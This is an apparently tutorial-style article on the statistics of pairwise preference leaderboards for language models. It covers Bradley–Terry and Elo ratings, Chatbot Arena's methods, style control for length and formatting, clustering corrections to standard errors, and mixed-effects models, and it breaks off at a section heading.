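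One possible reason is that the pairs were compared on different prompts or by different annotators. Another is that A's strengths happen to match B's weaknesses. For example, A may beat B mainly on coding prompts, where C is also good. The 69% depends on the statistical model's assumptions. Even if everyone agreed on how to rank the three responses to each prompt, A could beat B 60% of the time and B could beat C 60% of the time while A beat C anywhere from 20% to 100% of the time.

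If A beat C 55% of the time, the scores would still put the three models in the right order, but the direct comparison would be a better guide for choosing between A and C. A win rate below 50% would be a more serious problem, because A would beat B, B would beat C and C would beat A, and no ranking can represent such a cycle.

### The Elo scale

Leaderboards rarely publish scores in log-odds. Most convert them to the scale that Arpad Elo devised for chess ratings, where

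$$W(A,B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

and R_A and R_B are the two ratings. This is the Bradley–Terry formula in different units. One unit of log-odds is 400/ln 10, or about 174 Elo points.

| Rating difference | Win rate of the higher-rated language model |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 70 | 59.9% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

In December 2023, GPT-4-Turbo led Chatbot Arena with 1217 points, and an earlier version of GPT-4 had 1153. The 64-point difference implies that GPT-4-Turbo would win 59% of the time against the earlier version. The June version of GPT-3.5-Turbo was six points ahead of the March version, which implies a win rate of only 50.9%.

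Some scales with three- or four-digit scores use different units. *MAUVE* (2021), a study of machine-written text, also fitted a Bradley–Terry model to human judgements, but a 100-point difference on its scale corresponds to one unit of log-odds, or a win rate of 73%.

Analysts can avoid the problem by converting scores back into percentages. In *AutoDesign* (2026), eleven volunteers compared posters designed by AI systems, and the paper reports the probability that each system beats a randomly chosen alternative. For the best system, this probability was 64.0%, with a 95% interval of 55.2% to 77.8%. Such a percentage is easier to understand than a rating but, like any pooled win rate, it depends on the opponents.

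### Why Chatbot Arena stopped updating ratings vote by vote

People also use "Elo" for a method of calculating ratings, which is different from the scale. The method updates both ratings after every game. If S is A's result (1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie, 0 for a loss) and p is the win rate that the current ratings predict, A's new rating is

$$R_A' = R_A + K(S - p)$$

and B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. K controls the size of the steps. If A and B both start at 1000 and K is 32, the winner of the first game moves to 1016 and the loser to 984.

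Final Elo ratings depend on the order of the games. Suppose A and B meet 20 times and win 10 each. If A wins the first ten and B the last ten, B finishes about 130 points ahead, which implies that B would win 68% of future games. If the order is reversed, A finishes ahead by the same margin. The Bradley–Terry model gives them equal scores in both cases because it uses only the total number of wins for each.

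Counting recent games more heavily makes sense in chess, where players improve and decline, but much less sense for a language model whose weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same. Chatbot Arena nevertheless launched with Elo updating in May 2023, and Chiang and colleagues found that the ratings varied considerably. They tried adjusting K, but with a small K, new models' ratings would have risen too slowly. They then shuffled the votes into 1,000 random orders and calculated the ratings for each. This made the scores stable, but the confidence intervals were too wide because they included variation caused by the updating method.

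In December 2023, when it had more than 130,000 votes, Chatbot Arena switched to a Bradley–Terry model fitted to all its votes at once. It counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. The average ratings and the ranking hardly changed. The main improvement was in the confidence intervals, which now reflected how many votes each language model had.

The new method assumes that each language model stays the same, so Chiang and colleagues also stopped pooling votes for different versions of GPT-4. The March version scored 1201 and the June version 1152, which was a surprisingly large difference. Part of it could have been an artefact, because the site had retired the March version in June, so different voters had judged the two versions and the March version had never been compared with the newest models. Chiang and colleagues put it back online to collect direct comparisons, and after about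 1,000 new votes it was still performing well. They also warned that companies can change a hosted language model without notice, which breaks the assumption even when the version name stays the same.

### Comparing the ranking methods

*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) compared four ranking methods on human votes: Elo updating, the Bradley–Terry model, Glicko and a Markov chain. Glicko extends Elo by tracking how uncertain each rating is and adjusting uncertain ratings more. In the Markov chain method, imaginary walkers move between language models, usually going to the winner of a randomly chosen match. The language models where walkers spend the most time rank highest.

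They used two datasets. The Chatbot Arena dataset had 244,978 votes on 57 language models, spread very unevenly, with 954 to 30,416 votes per model. The SLAM dataset had 2,858 judgements on 11 language models, with 501 to 529 per model.

For the first test, Daynauth and colleagues took triples in which one language model won most of its comparisons with a second, and the second won most of its comparisons with a third. They counted how often the final ranking kept the three in that order. For the second test, they calculated scores from 75% of the data and predicted the number of wins in the rest. They compared the predictions with the actual wins using an F1 score, where 1 is perfect.

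| Method | Order kept, Arena | Order kept, SLAM | F1, Arena | F1, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 77.3% | 56.7% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Elo updating | 68.2% | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 56.5% | 53.3% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51.4% | 51.7% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

The Bradley–Terry model kept the most triples in order on both datasets. Its lead was large on Arena. On SLAM, all four percentages are multiples of 1/120, which suggests that there were 120 triples and that Bradley–Terry beat Elo by only five.

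The methods made almost equally good predictions on SLAM, where a plain win rate also produced nearly the same ranking as the Bradley–Terry model. Similar rankings are expected from a balanced design, because Bradley–Terry scores and total wins give exactly the same order when every pair of models is compared equally often.

The Bradley–Terry model's lower F1 score on Arena is harder to explain. Daynauth and colleagues say that it overestimated strong language models such as GPT-4-Turbo, and they attribute this to a known problem with rare events in logistic regression. But GPT-4-Turbo had 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses, so its losses were not rare. A correctly fitted Bradley–Terry model also reproduces each language model's total wins in the data used to fit it, so it should not systematically overestimate any of them on a random quarter of the same votes. Some other part of the analysis,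 such as the handling of ties, seems a more likely cause.

Daynauth and colleagues advise against Elo updating, despite its high F1 score on Arena. Elo's results depended heavily on K, and two runs that each used 10,000 random orders of the SLAM data ranked the same two language models differently. They recommend the Bradley–Terry model for small datasets and for large balanced ones, and Glicko for large uneven ones.

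The case against Elo updating is convincing for language models that don't change. The case for Glicko is weaker because it relies partly on the doubtful F1 result. Glicko does stop a new model from reaching the top after a few lucky wins, but readers can also see that such a model's Bradley–Terry score is uncertain from its confidence interval, and the analyst doesn't have to choose a starting value for each model's uncertainty.

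## How can the analysis adjust for position, length and formatting?

The Bradley–Terry model is a logistic regression, so an analyst can add predictors for things that may influence a judgement, such as which response was on the left or which was longer. The scores then estimate how the language models would compare if their responses were alike in those respects. Almost everyone would want to remove the effect of position. It is harder to decide whether to remove the effects of length and formatting, since a response may be longer because it is more complete.

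### Position

Sports statisticians have a similar problem, since teams tend to win more often at home. In 1977, Davidson and Beaver extended the Bradley–Terry model to include an advantage for whichever competitor comes first. For two responses side by side, their order-effect model is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta_L - \beta_R$$

where p is the probability that the left-hand response wins, β_L and β_R are the scores of the language models on the left and right, and α is the intercept that the basic version leaves out. If α is 0.1 and the two scores are equal, the left-hand response wins 52.5% of the time. Standard software, such as the package in *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), can estimate α along with the scores.

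Suppose that α is 0.4, a large effect, and that A and B are equally good. A then wins 59.9% of the time on the left and 40.1% on the right. If A is on the left in half the judgements, its overall win rate is the correct 50%. If A is on the left in 80% of them, its win rate is 55.9%, and collecting more judgements with the same split would not remove the bias. Including α in the regression would correct for it, as long as A is sometimes on the right.

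Random ordering rarely puts A on the left in exactly half of the judgements, but small imbalances hardly matter. If A is on the left in 58 of 100 judgements and α is 0.1, the imbalance adds 0.4 percentage points to A's win rate, which has a standard error of about 5 points.

Balancing the order stops position from favouring either language model, but position still pulls win rates towards 50%, because some verdicts depend on the side of the screen instead of the responses. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *OSCAR* that, for closely matched responses, this effect multiplies the log-odds by about 1 − D², where D is the left side's win rate minus the right side's when quality is equal. With α at 0.1, D is 0.05 and the shrinkage is negligible. If a judge picks the left-hand of two equally good responses 90% of the time, D is 0.8, and a 60% win rate shrinks to 53.7%. Some automated judges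 favour one position even more strongly. Human voters seem much less affected. In the 128,317 Arena votes that Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) analysed in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, the left-hand response won 34% and the right-hand response 35%. The rest were ties or "both are bad".

### Battles inside an existing chat

In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its direct chats, in which a visitor talks to one language model, into battles between two randomly drawn models. It found that voters in these battles favoured the left-hand response and favoured models from the organisation whose model had written the earlier turns. On 12 May, Arena began counting these votes on its leaderboards and added a predictor for each bias. The changelog does not give the coefficients of these predictors.

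Drawing the two language models at random does not cancel the second bias. Visitors choose which chatbots they talk to, so a company with a popular chatbot would get the advantage more often than its rivals.

A rival leaderboard, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), has a stronger form of the same problem because one of the two responses always comes from the language model that the user is already talking to. Scale AI's regression therefore includes an intercept and an indicator for that model, even before any adjustment for style.

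### Adding length and formatting

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced what Arena calls style control. LMSYS, the research group behind Chatbot Arena, added four predictors to the regression: the differences between the two responses in length, headings, lists and bold text. With a position intercept as well, which LMSYS left out, the equation is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta_L - \beta_R + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4$$

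Each z is positive when the left-hand response has more of the feature. LMSYS divided each difference by the two responses' total, so proportions matter more than absolute amounts. Responses of 500 and 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) differ by 0.02 on this scale, and responses of 20 and 40 tokens by 0.33. LMSYS then rescaled each predictor to a standard deviation of 1.

LMSYS estimated a coefficient of 0.249 for length, so when two language models have equal scores, a response that is one standard deviation longer wins 56.2% of the time. The other coefficients were 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. Long responses tend to contain more lists, so the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111 when LMSYS left length out.

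Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, a gap of 0.405 in log-odds, and A's responses are typically one standard deviation longer. Length accounts for about 0.249 of the gap. The remaining 0.156 implies a win rate of 54% at equal length. If A's responses were two standard deviations longer, B would be slightly ahead at equal length. On the real leaderboard, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th after adjustment and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

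The regression can adjust for length only because each language model's responses vary in length. If A's responses were always long and B's always short, it could barely separate a preference for long responses from a preference for A. It estimates the effect of length from whether A wins less often in battles where A's response is shorter than usual or B's is longer.

Estimating such effects well takes many votes. In Huang, Wang and colleagues' *RSI Arena* (2026), ten AI agents each trained a language model from the same starting point, and visitors compared the results in two rounds. The rounds had only 795 and 1,096 usable votes, and the coefficient for bold text was 0.223 in the first (95% interval 0.030 to 0.445) and −0.007 in the second (−0.162 to 0.164). The adjustment still changed the main result of the first round. NVIDIA's own version led the best agent-trained one by 1,182 points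 to 1,161 before the adjustment, and by 1,095 to 1,094 after it.

Adjusting for a bias that does not exist can also make the results less accurate. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) simulated an unbiased automated judge and tried to identify the best items from its verdicts. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model identified 86% of them, compared with 79% for a version that also estimated a bias.

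### The compar:IA study

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed votes from compar:IA, a public comparison site run by the French government. They kept 137,293 French-language votes that named a winner and used 137,113 of these, covering 116 language models, in their main analysis of formatting. About 11% of the conversations continued after the vote, so they measured only the text the voter could have seen before voting. Response A won 49.94% of the votes, so there was no sign of a position effect.

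They counted bold passages, headings, list items, code blocks and emoji, and fitted these features first one at a time and then together. A larger regression added length, readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary. They measured variety mainly by the share of different words within a moving window of 50 words. This share does not automatically fall as a response gets longer, as the share in the whole text does. The table gives the change in the odds of winning for a difference of one standard deviation in a feature, with 95% bootstrap intervals for the main estimates.

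| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% (16.0 to 22.4) | +11.0% (8.8 to 13.6) |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% (3.0 to 12.6) | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% (4.5 to 9.0) | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% (1.5 to 5.4) | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (−0.8 to 4.5) | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% (5.7 to 10.6) |
| Variety of vocabulary | | | +16.8% (14.9 to 18.9) |

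An 11% increase in the odds raises a 50% win rate to 52.6%. These figures can't be compared with LMSYS's coefficients, because Zilinskas and colleagues used plain differences instead of proportional ones. The last column uses only the 127,092 votes with complete measurements. On those same votes, adding length and language to the regression lowers the estimate for bold text from 20.4% to 11.0%, so the drop is not due to the change of sample.

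The estimates for bold text and vocabulary changed least between versions of the analysis. The other estimates are hard to separate because longer responses also tend to have more headings and lists. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) had the same difficulty in *DSArena*, where users compared data analysis reports. A report with one standard deviation more words had 1.28 times the odds of winning when the regression included no other features, but 0.81 times the odds (interval 0.52 to 1.26) when it included eight others.

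A single coefficient can also obscure how much an effect varies between situations. Zilinskas and colleagues found that extra length raised the odds of winning by 44.6% per standard deviation among shorter responses, but by only 6.3% among longer ones. Bold text raised the odds by 15.8% when the vote followed one user message and by 3.1% when it followed several. Code blocks raised the odds in coding tasks and lowered them in writing tasks, although the keyword rules that sorted prompts into tasks were rough. Arena found a similar problem in August 2025 with its leaderboard for language models that search the web. Style had different effects there than in ordinary chat, so Arena made the unadjusted Bradley–Terry ranking the default while it studied those effects.

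In the ranking from compar:IA's votes, adjusting for formatting alone moved Mistral Large 2512 from 3rd to 24th, Mistral Medium 2508 from 2nd to 15th and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. The ratings before and after adjustment still had a correlation of 0.985. Many language models have similar ratings, so a small change in rating can move a model past many others. When the adjustment also included length and language, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places. GPT-5.3 rose 43 places and gpt-oss-120b fell 48.

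### Is length a distraction or part of the answer?

LMSYS described style control as a first step towards separating style from substance, and warned that length might be correlated with quality. If it is, adjusting for length can remove some of the quality that the score should measure, which statisticians call over-adjustment. For example, voters may prefer a response that explains its reasoning to one that gives only the conclusion, because the explanation helps them check the answer. The explanation also makes the response longer, so the regression attributes part of its advantage to length.

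Some platforms adjust for features that look even more like substance. *MedArena* (2026), which compares language models using clinicians' votes, includes citations among its style variables, although doctors may have good reason to want sources. Scale AI adjusts for loading time because its users preferred slower responses. It suspects that they take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but slower models may also give better answers because they do more computation. Adjusting for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from 2nd to 7th. In Arena's *Sentiment Control*, which added emoji and tone to the adjustment, very negative responses beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena thinks this is probably because some users ask a chatbot to "roast" them, in which case the negative tone is part of the request.

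There is also evidence that presentation distracts people. Sun and colleagues looked at 37 pairs of reports in which three automated judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Human users chose the more correct report in only 15 pairs. The sample is small, and the automated judges decided which report was more correct, but the result fits Chiang and colleagues' finding that ordinary voters miss factual errors.

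Fradkin and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by having a language model score the accuracy of every response from 0 to 10. They included this score in the regression along with thirteen style features. Accuracy mattered most to voters, but style still mattered at equal accuracy, and voters differed in their taste for length and tables. Style is therefore less likely to be only a stand-in for accuracy, but it could still be a stand-in for other kinds of quality, such as completeness, the reason users gave most often in Sun and colleagues' study.

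If the adjustment mainly removed the effect of distractions, adjusted rankings might agree better with tests of capability. Zilinskas and colleagues found no such improvement on seven benchmarks. On the broadest, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the rank correlation was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting and 0.635 after the full adjustment. Adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, but every interval for the change included zero. Each comparison covered only 10 to 38 language models, too few to determine whether adjustment improves agreement.

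Adjustment is easier to justify for automated judges than for human votes. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) adjusted an automated judge's verdicts to estimate what the judge would prefer if both responses were the same length, and this raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking from 0.94 to 0.98. The target was human preference, so the judge's bias toward long responses was an error in predicting it. Human votes have no such external target unless the analyst chooses one.

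LMSYS and Zilinskas and colleagues both propose varying the presentation at random, an experiment that could settle part of the question. This would work well for bold text, because a researcher can remove the bold without changing the words. It would work less well for length, because cutting a response from 600 words to 200 also changes its content.

### Which score to report

The unadjusted score estimates which language model people prefer when each responds as it normally does. Someone choosing a chatbot usually needs to know this, and estimating it requires no theory about why people prefer one model. The adjusted score estimates which model they would prefer if the two responses had the same length and formatting, which is more useful to a developer who plans to control length and formatting with a system prompt. Such instructions can have a large effect. Fradkin and colleagues estimated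 that telling Gemini 2.5 Pro about a user's tastes would give it a 68% win rate over its own ordinary responses. This figure is a prediction from their statistical model, not a count of new votes.

Another reason to adjust public leaderboards is that companies compete for places on them. In April 2025, LMArena stated that the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (notice reproduced in Willison, 2025). That version fell in the ranking when LMArena adjusted for style, sentiment and emoji. Adjustment weakens the incentive to pad and decorate responses, but may not remove it. In *RSI Arena*, one agent used the first round's votes to retrain its language model, and the median response grew from 61 to 508 tokens. The model's style-adjusted rating went from 207 points below that of NVIDIA's version to 35 below. The longer responses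 may have been much better, or the adjustment may have been too weak for very short ones.

Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings and stating what the adjustment removes. This seems right, especially if the analyst chooses the predictors before seeing how they affect the ranking. On compar:IA's live leaderboard on 27 July 2026, style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium 2508 from 2nd to 28th. The site shows the adjusted ranking by default, so visitors who don't change the setting would not see that voters had put Mistral Medium near the top.

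## What changes when the same people and prompts supply many judgements?

The correct confidence intervals become wider, often much wider. The formulas so far assume that judgements are independent, but one person's judgements tend to resemble each other, and so do different people's judgements of the same two responses. Statisticians call this clustering. In a small panel, 140 judgements from seven people may provide only as much information as about 42 independent ones. Analysts can correct for clustering if they know who made each judgement, but public arenas often don't release that information.

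### Where the correlation comes from

If language model X writes longer answers than language model Y, an annotator who likes long answers will, across prompts, choose X more often than most people do. Such tastes would mostly cancel out if each judgement came from a different person, but when one annotator supplies twenty judgements, the same taste affects all twenty.

Judgements of the same two responses are correlated because everyone is comparing the same texts. If model Y makes an obvious mistake on one prompt, nearly everyone who sees its response will prefer model X's. Seven such judgements are good evidence about those two texts, but weak evidence about how often Y makes mistakes. Fresh responses to the same prompt would weaken the correlation but probably not remove it, since some prompts suit X better.

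The variance of a sum of judgements includes a covariance for every pair. The usual standard error formula sets these covariances to zero. When judgements are clustered by person or prompt, many of the covariances are positive, so the formula gives a standard error that is too small.

A guide from tidyverse, a family of packages for the programming language R, seems to warn of the opposite error, in which ignoring the correlation makes an analysis miss real differences. This warning applies to paired differences, as in the earlier example of two language models judged against the same baseline. The variance formula for a single win rate adds the covariances instead of subtracting them.

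### The design effect

Suppose that A annotators each judge the same P pairs of responses once. The judgement of annotator i on pair j is

$$z_{ij} = W + a_i + p_j + e_{ij}$$

where W is X's win rate over Y, a_i is annotator i's extra tendency to favour X, p_j is the extra tendency of pair j to produce wins for X, and e_ij is everything else. Treat these three terms as independent draws with mean zero and variances σ_a², σ_p² and σ_e². They add up to σ², the variance of one judgement, which is W(1−W) if there are no ties. The annotators' share of the variance is ρ_a = σ_a²/σ², and the pairs' share is ρ_p = σ_p²/σ². The correlation between two judgements by the same annotator on different pairs is also ρ_a.

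The observed win rate averages over A annotator terms, P pair terms and AP leftover terms, so its variance is

$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{A} + \frac{\sigma_p^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{AP}$$

Independent judgements would give σ²/(AP). The design effect is the first variance divided by the second. Since σ_e²/σ² is 1 − ρ_a − ρ_p, the division gives

$$D = P\rho_a + A\rho_p + (1-\rho_a-\rho_p) = 1 + (P-1)\rho_a + (A-1)\rho_p$$

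Each judgement shares its annotator with P − 1 others and its pair of responses with A − 1 others, which explains the two multipliers.

If 7 annotators each judge the same 20 pairs, with ρ_a = 0.10 and ρ_p = 0.07, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.10 + 6 × 0.07 = 3.32. The 140 judgements are then equivalent to about 42 independent ones (140/3.32). If W is 60%, the standard error rises from 4.1 percentage points to 7.5. An annotator share of 0.10 means that the annotators' personal win rates for X have a standard deviation of about 15 points, which does not require extreme annotators.

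More judgements from the same seven people soon stop helping, because the term σ_a²/A does not shrink as P grows. The table shows how many independent judgements would give the same precision as each design.

| Total judgements | Same 7 annotators, more pairs | Same 20 pairs, more annotators |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 42 | 42 |
| 280 | 53 | 73 |
| 700 | 62 | 133 |
| 1,400 | 66 | 181 |
| No limit | 70 | 286 |

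Seven people can never supply more information than A/ρ_a = 70 independent judgements, however many pairs they judge. If the budget allows only 140 judgements, it is better to divide them among more people. If twenty people each judged seven pairs that nobody else saw, the design effect would be 1 + 6 × 0.10 = 1.6, and the 140 judgements would be as informative as about 87 independent ones. But with no shared pairs, the researchers could not measure how often annotators agree.

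Even a very small correlation matters if each annotator judges many examples. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) drew on two such panels. MultiPref's 189 annotators judged an average of 225 examples each, and HelpSteer2's roughly 1,000 annotators averaged 75. If all of an annotator's judgements compared the same two language models, a ρ_a of 0.01 would multiply the variance by 3.2 in a panel like MultiPref's and by 1.7 in one like HelpSteer2's.

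### Correcting the standard error

Suppose the seven annotators prefer X in 7, 9, 10, 12, 13, 16 and 17 of their 20 judgements. That makes 84 wins in 140, or 60%. The simplest correction is to average within clusters, treating the seven annotators' win rates as the data. These rates run from 35% to 85%, with a standard deviation of 18.3 points, so the standard error of their mean is 18.3/√7 = 6.9 points. Because there are only seven rates, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.45, from the t distribution with six degrees of freedom, instead of 1.96. This gives an interval of 43.1% to 76.9%.

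Averaging gives every annotator equal weight. This makes no difference here, but it can change both the win rate and its standard error when some annotators make far more judgements than others.

Cluster-robust standard errors keep every judgement in the analysis. The analyst subtracts the overall win rate from each judgement, adds up the remainders for each annotator, squares the seven totals and adds them together. Dividing by the squared number of judgements gives the variance:

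$$\frac{(-5)^2+(-3)^2+(-2)^2+0^2+1^2+4^2+5^2}{140^2} = \frac{80}{19{,}600}$$

After a standard correction of 7/6 for the small number of clusters, the standard error is again 6.9 points. This method has the advantage of also working for regressions, including the Bradley–Terry model, where software adds up each annotator's contributions to the slope of the log-likelihood instead of the remainders.

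Neither calculation allows for the choice of prompts. All seven people judged the same 20 pairs, so an unusually favourable set of pairs would raise all seven win rates together and would not show up in the differences between them. Two-way clustering accounts for this. It adds the variance clustered by annotator to the variance clustered by pair, then subtracts the variance with no clustering, because the sum counts each judgement's own noise twice. For the table, suppose the seven annotators gave X between two and seven wins on each pair, with a typical amount of variation.

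| Clustering | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 points | 51.9% to 68.1% |
| By pair | 4.7 points | 50.2% to 69.8% |
| By annotator | 6.9 points | 43.1% to 76.9% |
| By both | 7.2 points | 42.3% to 77.7% |

An analyst who clustered only by pair would conclude that people prefer X. That would be a fair conclusion about these seven annotators on similar prompts, but not about the wider population they came from. A 2022 paper by Alberto Abadie and colleagues, which Miller cites, makes the related point that whether to cluster depends on how the researchers drew the sample, not just on whether the data are correlated.

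Each resample in the cluster bootstrap draws seven annotators with replacement and keeps all 20 judgements from each one drawn. The spread of the resulting win rates gives the standard error. To allow for prompts too, the analyst can resample annotators and pairs separately, but this tends to make the interval too wide because it counts the leftover noise about three times.

All these methods assume that the clusters are independent of each other and numerous enough to represent the population. They make no assumption about how tastes are distributed, unlike a mixed-effects logistic model, which adds a random effect for each annotator. But they have to estimate how much people vary from those in the study, and seven are too few to do this well. Even if personal win rates followed a normal curve, a standard error estimated from seven people could easily be half the correct value or one and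 a half times it. The t distribution allows for this, but only if the normal curve is a reasonable approximation. The ordinary cluster bootstrap does not, and in the example its standard error is only 6.4 points. Several dozen annotators are a safer minimum, and more are needed if a few of them supply most of the judgements.

### Public data without voter identities

All of these corrections require the analyst to know which judgements came from the same person or prompt. The 33,000 votes that Arena released in 2023 include an anonymised identifier for each of more than 13,000 voters. The 140,000 votes from July 2025 have a session identifier but no voter identifier. Arena (2026) lists no newer release of text votes among its research posts up to 12 November. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) released 6,858 votes on websites built by language models. It describes each row as containing the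 prompt, the models' working steps, the two websites and the verdict, and does not mention a voter.

In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) treat each vote in the July 2025 release as a separate user for simplicity, though they acknowledge that one person may have cast several. Their finding that five rankings cover over 96% of votes therefore doesn't show that those rankings cover the same share of people.

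The French site compar:IA requires no account and keeps only short-term session identifiers, which protects privacy and makes it easier to take part (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026, *compar:IA*). Schools and workshops use the site heavily, and some workshops have groups discuss the answers together. Votes from different people in the same room may therefore be correlated, which even a voter identifier would not reveal.

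Repeated prompts are a smaller problem on Arena because they are rare, as Stanford AIMS Lab notes. Arena also limits how many votes it counts for the most frequent prompts. This filter removed about 10% of votes when Arena described it in July 2025.

Without voter identities, analysts usually resample single battles. This estimates how much the scores would vary if every vote were independent, so it treats fifty votes from one person like votes from fifty people. When votes from the same person are positively correlated, the resulting interval is too narrow. Arena found that its bootstrap intervals closely matched those from a formula, but both methods treat votes as independent, so their agreement is not evidence about the effect of clustering. The introductory example for Arena-Rank, the ranking software that LMArena published in December 2025, loads only the names of the two language models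 and the winner, not voter identities.

*Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) found that 115 of the 13,383 voters in the 2023 release had at least 25 battles each. They averaged 59 different prompts, with a standard deviation of 57 and a maximum of 380, so fewer than 1% of voters supplied about a fifth of the votes. When clusters differ in size, the P in the design effect becomes the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the total number of votes. Here that is about 25, compared with an average of 2.5 votes per voter. With a ρ_a of 0.10, the design effect from voters alone would be 3.4, whereas using the average would give 1.15. The right ρ_a for a leaderboard score is probably lower, since each voter sees many different language models, but nobody can estimate it from data without voter identities.

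An analyst can partly solve this problem by using session identifiers to cluster the July 2025 votes, but this doesn't link the votes of people who return in a later session. Keeping only the first vote in each session would remove the correlation within sessions, but it would change what the scores measure. LMArena found that including later votes lowered the scores of all Gemini models and raised that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, partly because later responses continue a conversation that other language models have begun.

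In their study of formatting on compar:IA, Zilinskas and colleagues tried resampling whole weeks. In the analysis of formatting alone, the interval for the effect of bold text widened from 16.0%–22.4% to 15.2%–23.6%, while the intervals from the larger regression hardly changed. The researchers caution that weekly resampling is no substitute for clustering by user. The small changes are still mildly reassuring, because weekly resampling keeps a person's votes together if they all fall in the same week, but it would miss much of the correlation among regular visitors' votes.

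Arena could compute intervals clustered by voter and publish only those intervals, without revealing anyone's identity. Since September 2025, it has removed votes from users with anomalous voting patterns, so it can link at least some votes to the people who cast them.

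## What does a mixed-effects logistic model add?

A mixed-effects logistic model estimates the win rate and how much preferences vary across annotators and across response pairs. Its confidence interval accounts for both kinds of variation, but so do the corrections in the previous section, so a better interval is seldom the reason to use the model. The estimates of variation can be useful in themselves. For example, they can show that a result depended more on the choice of annotators than on the choice of responses. The model assumes that annotators' tastes are normally distributed on the log-odds scale, which can't be confirmed with a small panel.

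### Annotator effects and pair effects

Let p_ij be the probability that annotator i prefers language model X's response in pair j. The simplest version is

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \beta_0 + u_i + v_j$$

The intercept β₀ is the same for every annotator and pair. The annotator effect u_i is annotator i's extra tendency to prefer X, and the pair effect v_j is pair j's extra tendency to produce wins for X. Both are random effects, drawn from normal distributions with mean zero and variances σ_a² and σ_p² respectively. The earlier derivation of the design effect added similar terms to the win rate itself, but adding them to the log-odds keeps every probability between 0 and 1.

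If β₀ is 0.405, a typical annotator prefers X in 60% of typical pairs. If σ_a² is 0.5, an annotator one standard deviation above the mean prefers X in 75% of them, and an annotator one standard deviation below prefers it in 43%.

Statisticians call annotator and pair effects crossed when each annotator judges several pairs and several annotators judge each pair. This overlap makes it possible to distinguish an annotator who usually favours X from a pair in which X's response is unusually good. On a public platform, where two people rarely judge the same pair of responses, the data can't separate the pair effect from the noise in a single vote.

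The fit also gives an estimate for each annotator. Suppose two annotators each preferred X 80% of the time, one in 4 of 5 judgements and the other in 40 of 50. With the values above and no differences between pairs, their estimated win rates for X are 67% and 77%. Both estimates move from 80% towards the typical 60%. The first moves further because five judgements are weak evidence of an unusual taste. This is called partial pooling, and it is useful when some annotators have made few judgements.

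### How software fits it

Nobody observes u_i or v_j, so the likelihood averages over all the values they could take. With seven annotators and 20 pairs, this average is an integral over 27 unknowns, and it has no exact formula. The R package lme4 normally uses the Laplace approximation, which replaces the function under the integral with a normal curve centred on its peak. This is fast, but it can be inaccurate when each annotator or pair has only a few win/loss judgements.

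The alternative is Bayesian sampling, which *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) recommends for evaluations with limited data. The analyst chooses prior distributions for the intercept and the variances, and software draws thousands of sets of values that are plausible given the priors and the data. The resulting interval for the win rate includes uncertainty about the variances. With only a few annotators, the prior for σ_a² can noticeably affect the interval, so it is worth trying more than one prior.

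Sometimes the best-fitting variance is exactly zero, which lme4 reports as a singular fit. This happens when, for example, win rates differ between pairs no more than they would by chance. A small sample can easily hide a moderate variance, so an estimate of zero doesn't show that all the pairs are alike. A Bayesian fit averages over all the variances that remain plausible instead of using zero alone.

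### The typical annotator and the average

Converting the intercept back to a percentage gives the win rate for a typical annotator judging a typical pair, with u and v both zero. The average over all annotators and pairs is a different number:

$$W = \mathbb{E}_{u,v}\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+u+v)}}\right]$$

Suppose that β₀ is 0.405 and the two variances add up to 2. The typical win rate is then 60%, but the average is about 57% because the logistic curve flattens towards the ends. A combined effect one standard deviation above zero raises the win rate from 60% to 86%, a gain of 26 percentage points, while one standard deviation below zero lowers it to 27%, a loss of 33 points.

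The average win rate is always closer to 50% than the typical win rate. With the same variances, a typical win rate of 90% corresponds to an average of 84%. Both figures put the same language model ahead, as long as the random effects are symmetrical about zero.

The win rate defined in the first section is the average. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) defines a population's preference in the same way, as the mean of its members' individual probabilities. Comparing a mixed-effects estimate with an ordinary win rate therefore requires averaging over the random effects first. Software can do this by drawing many values of u and v and averaging the resulting probabilities.

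### Seven readers and sixty pairs of stories

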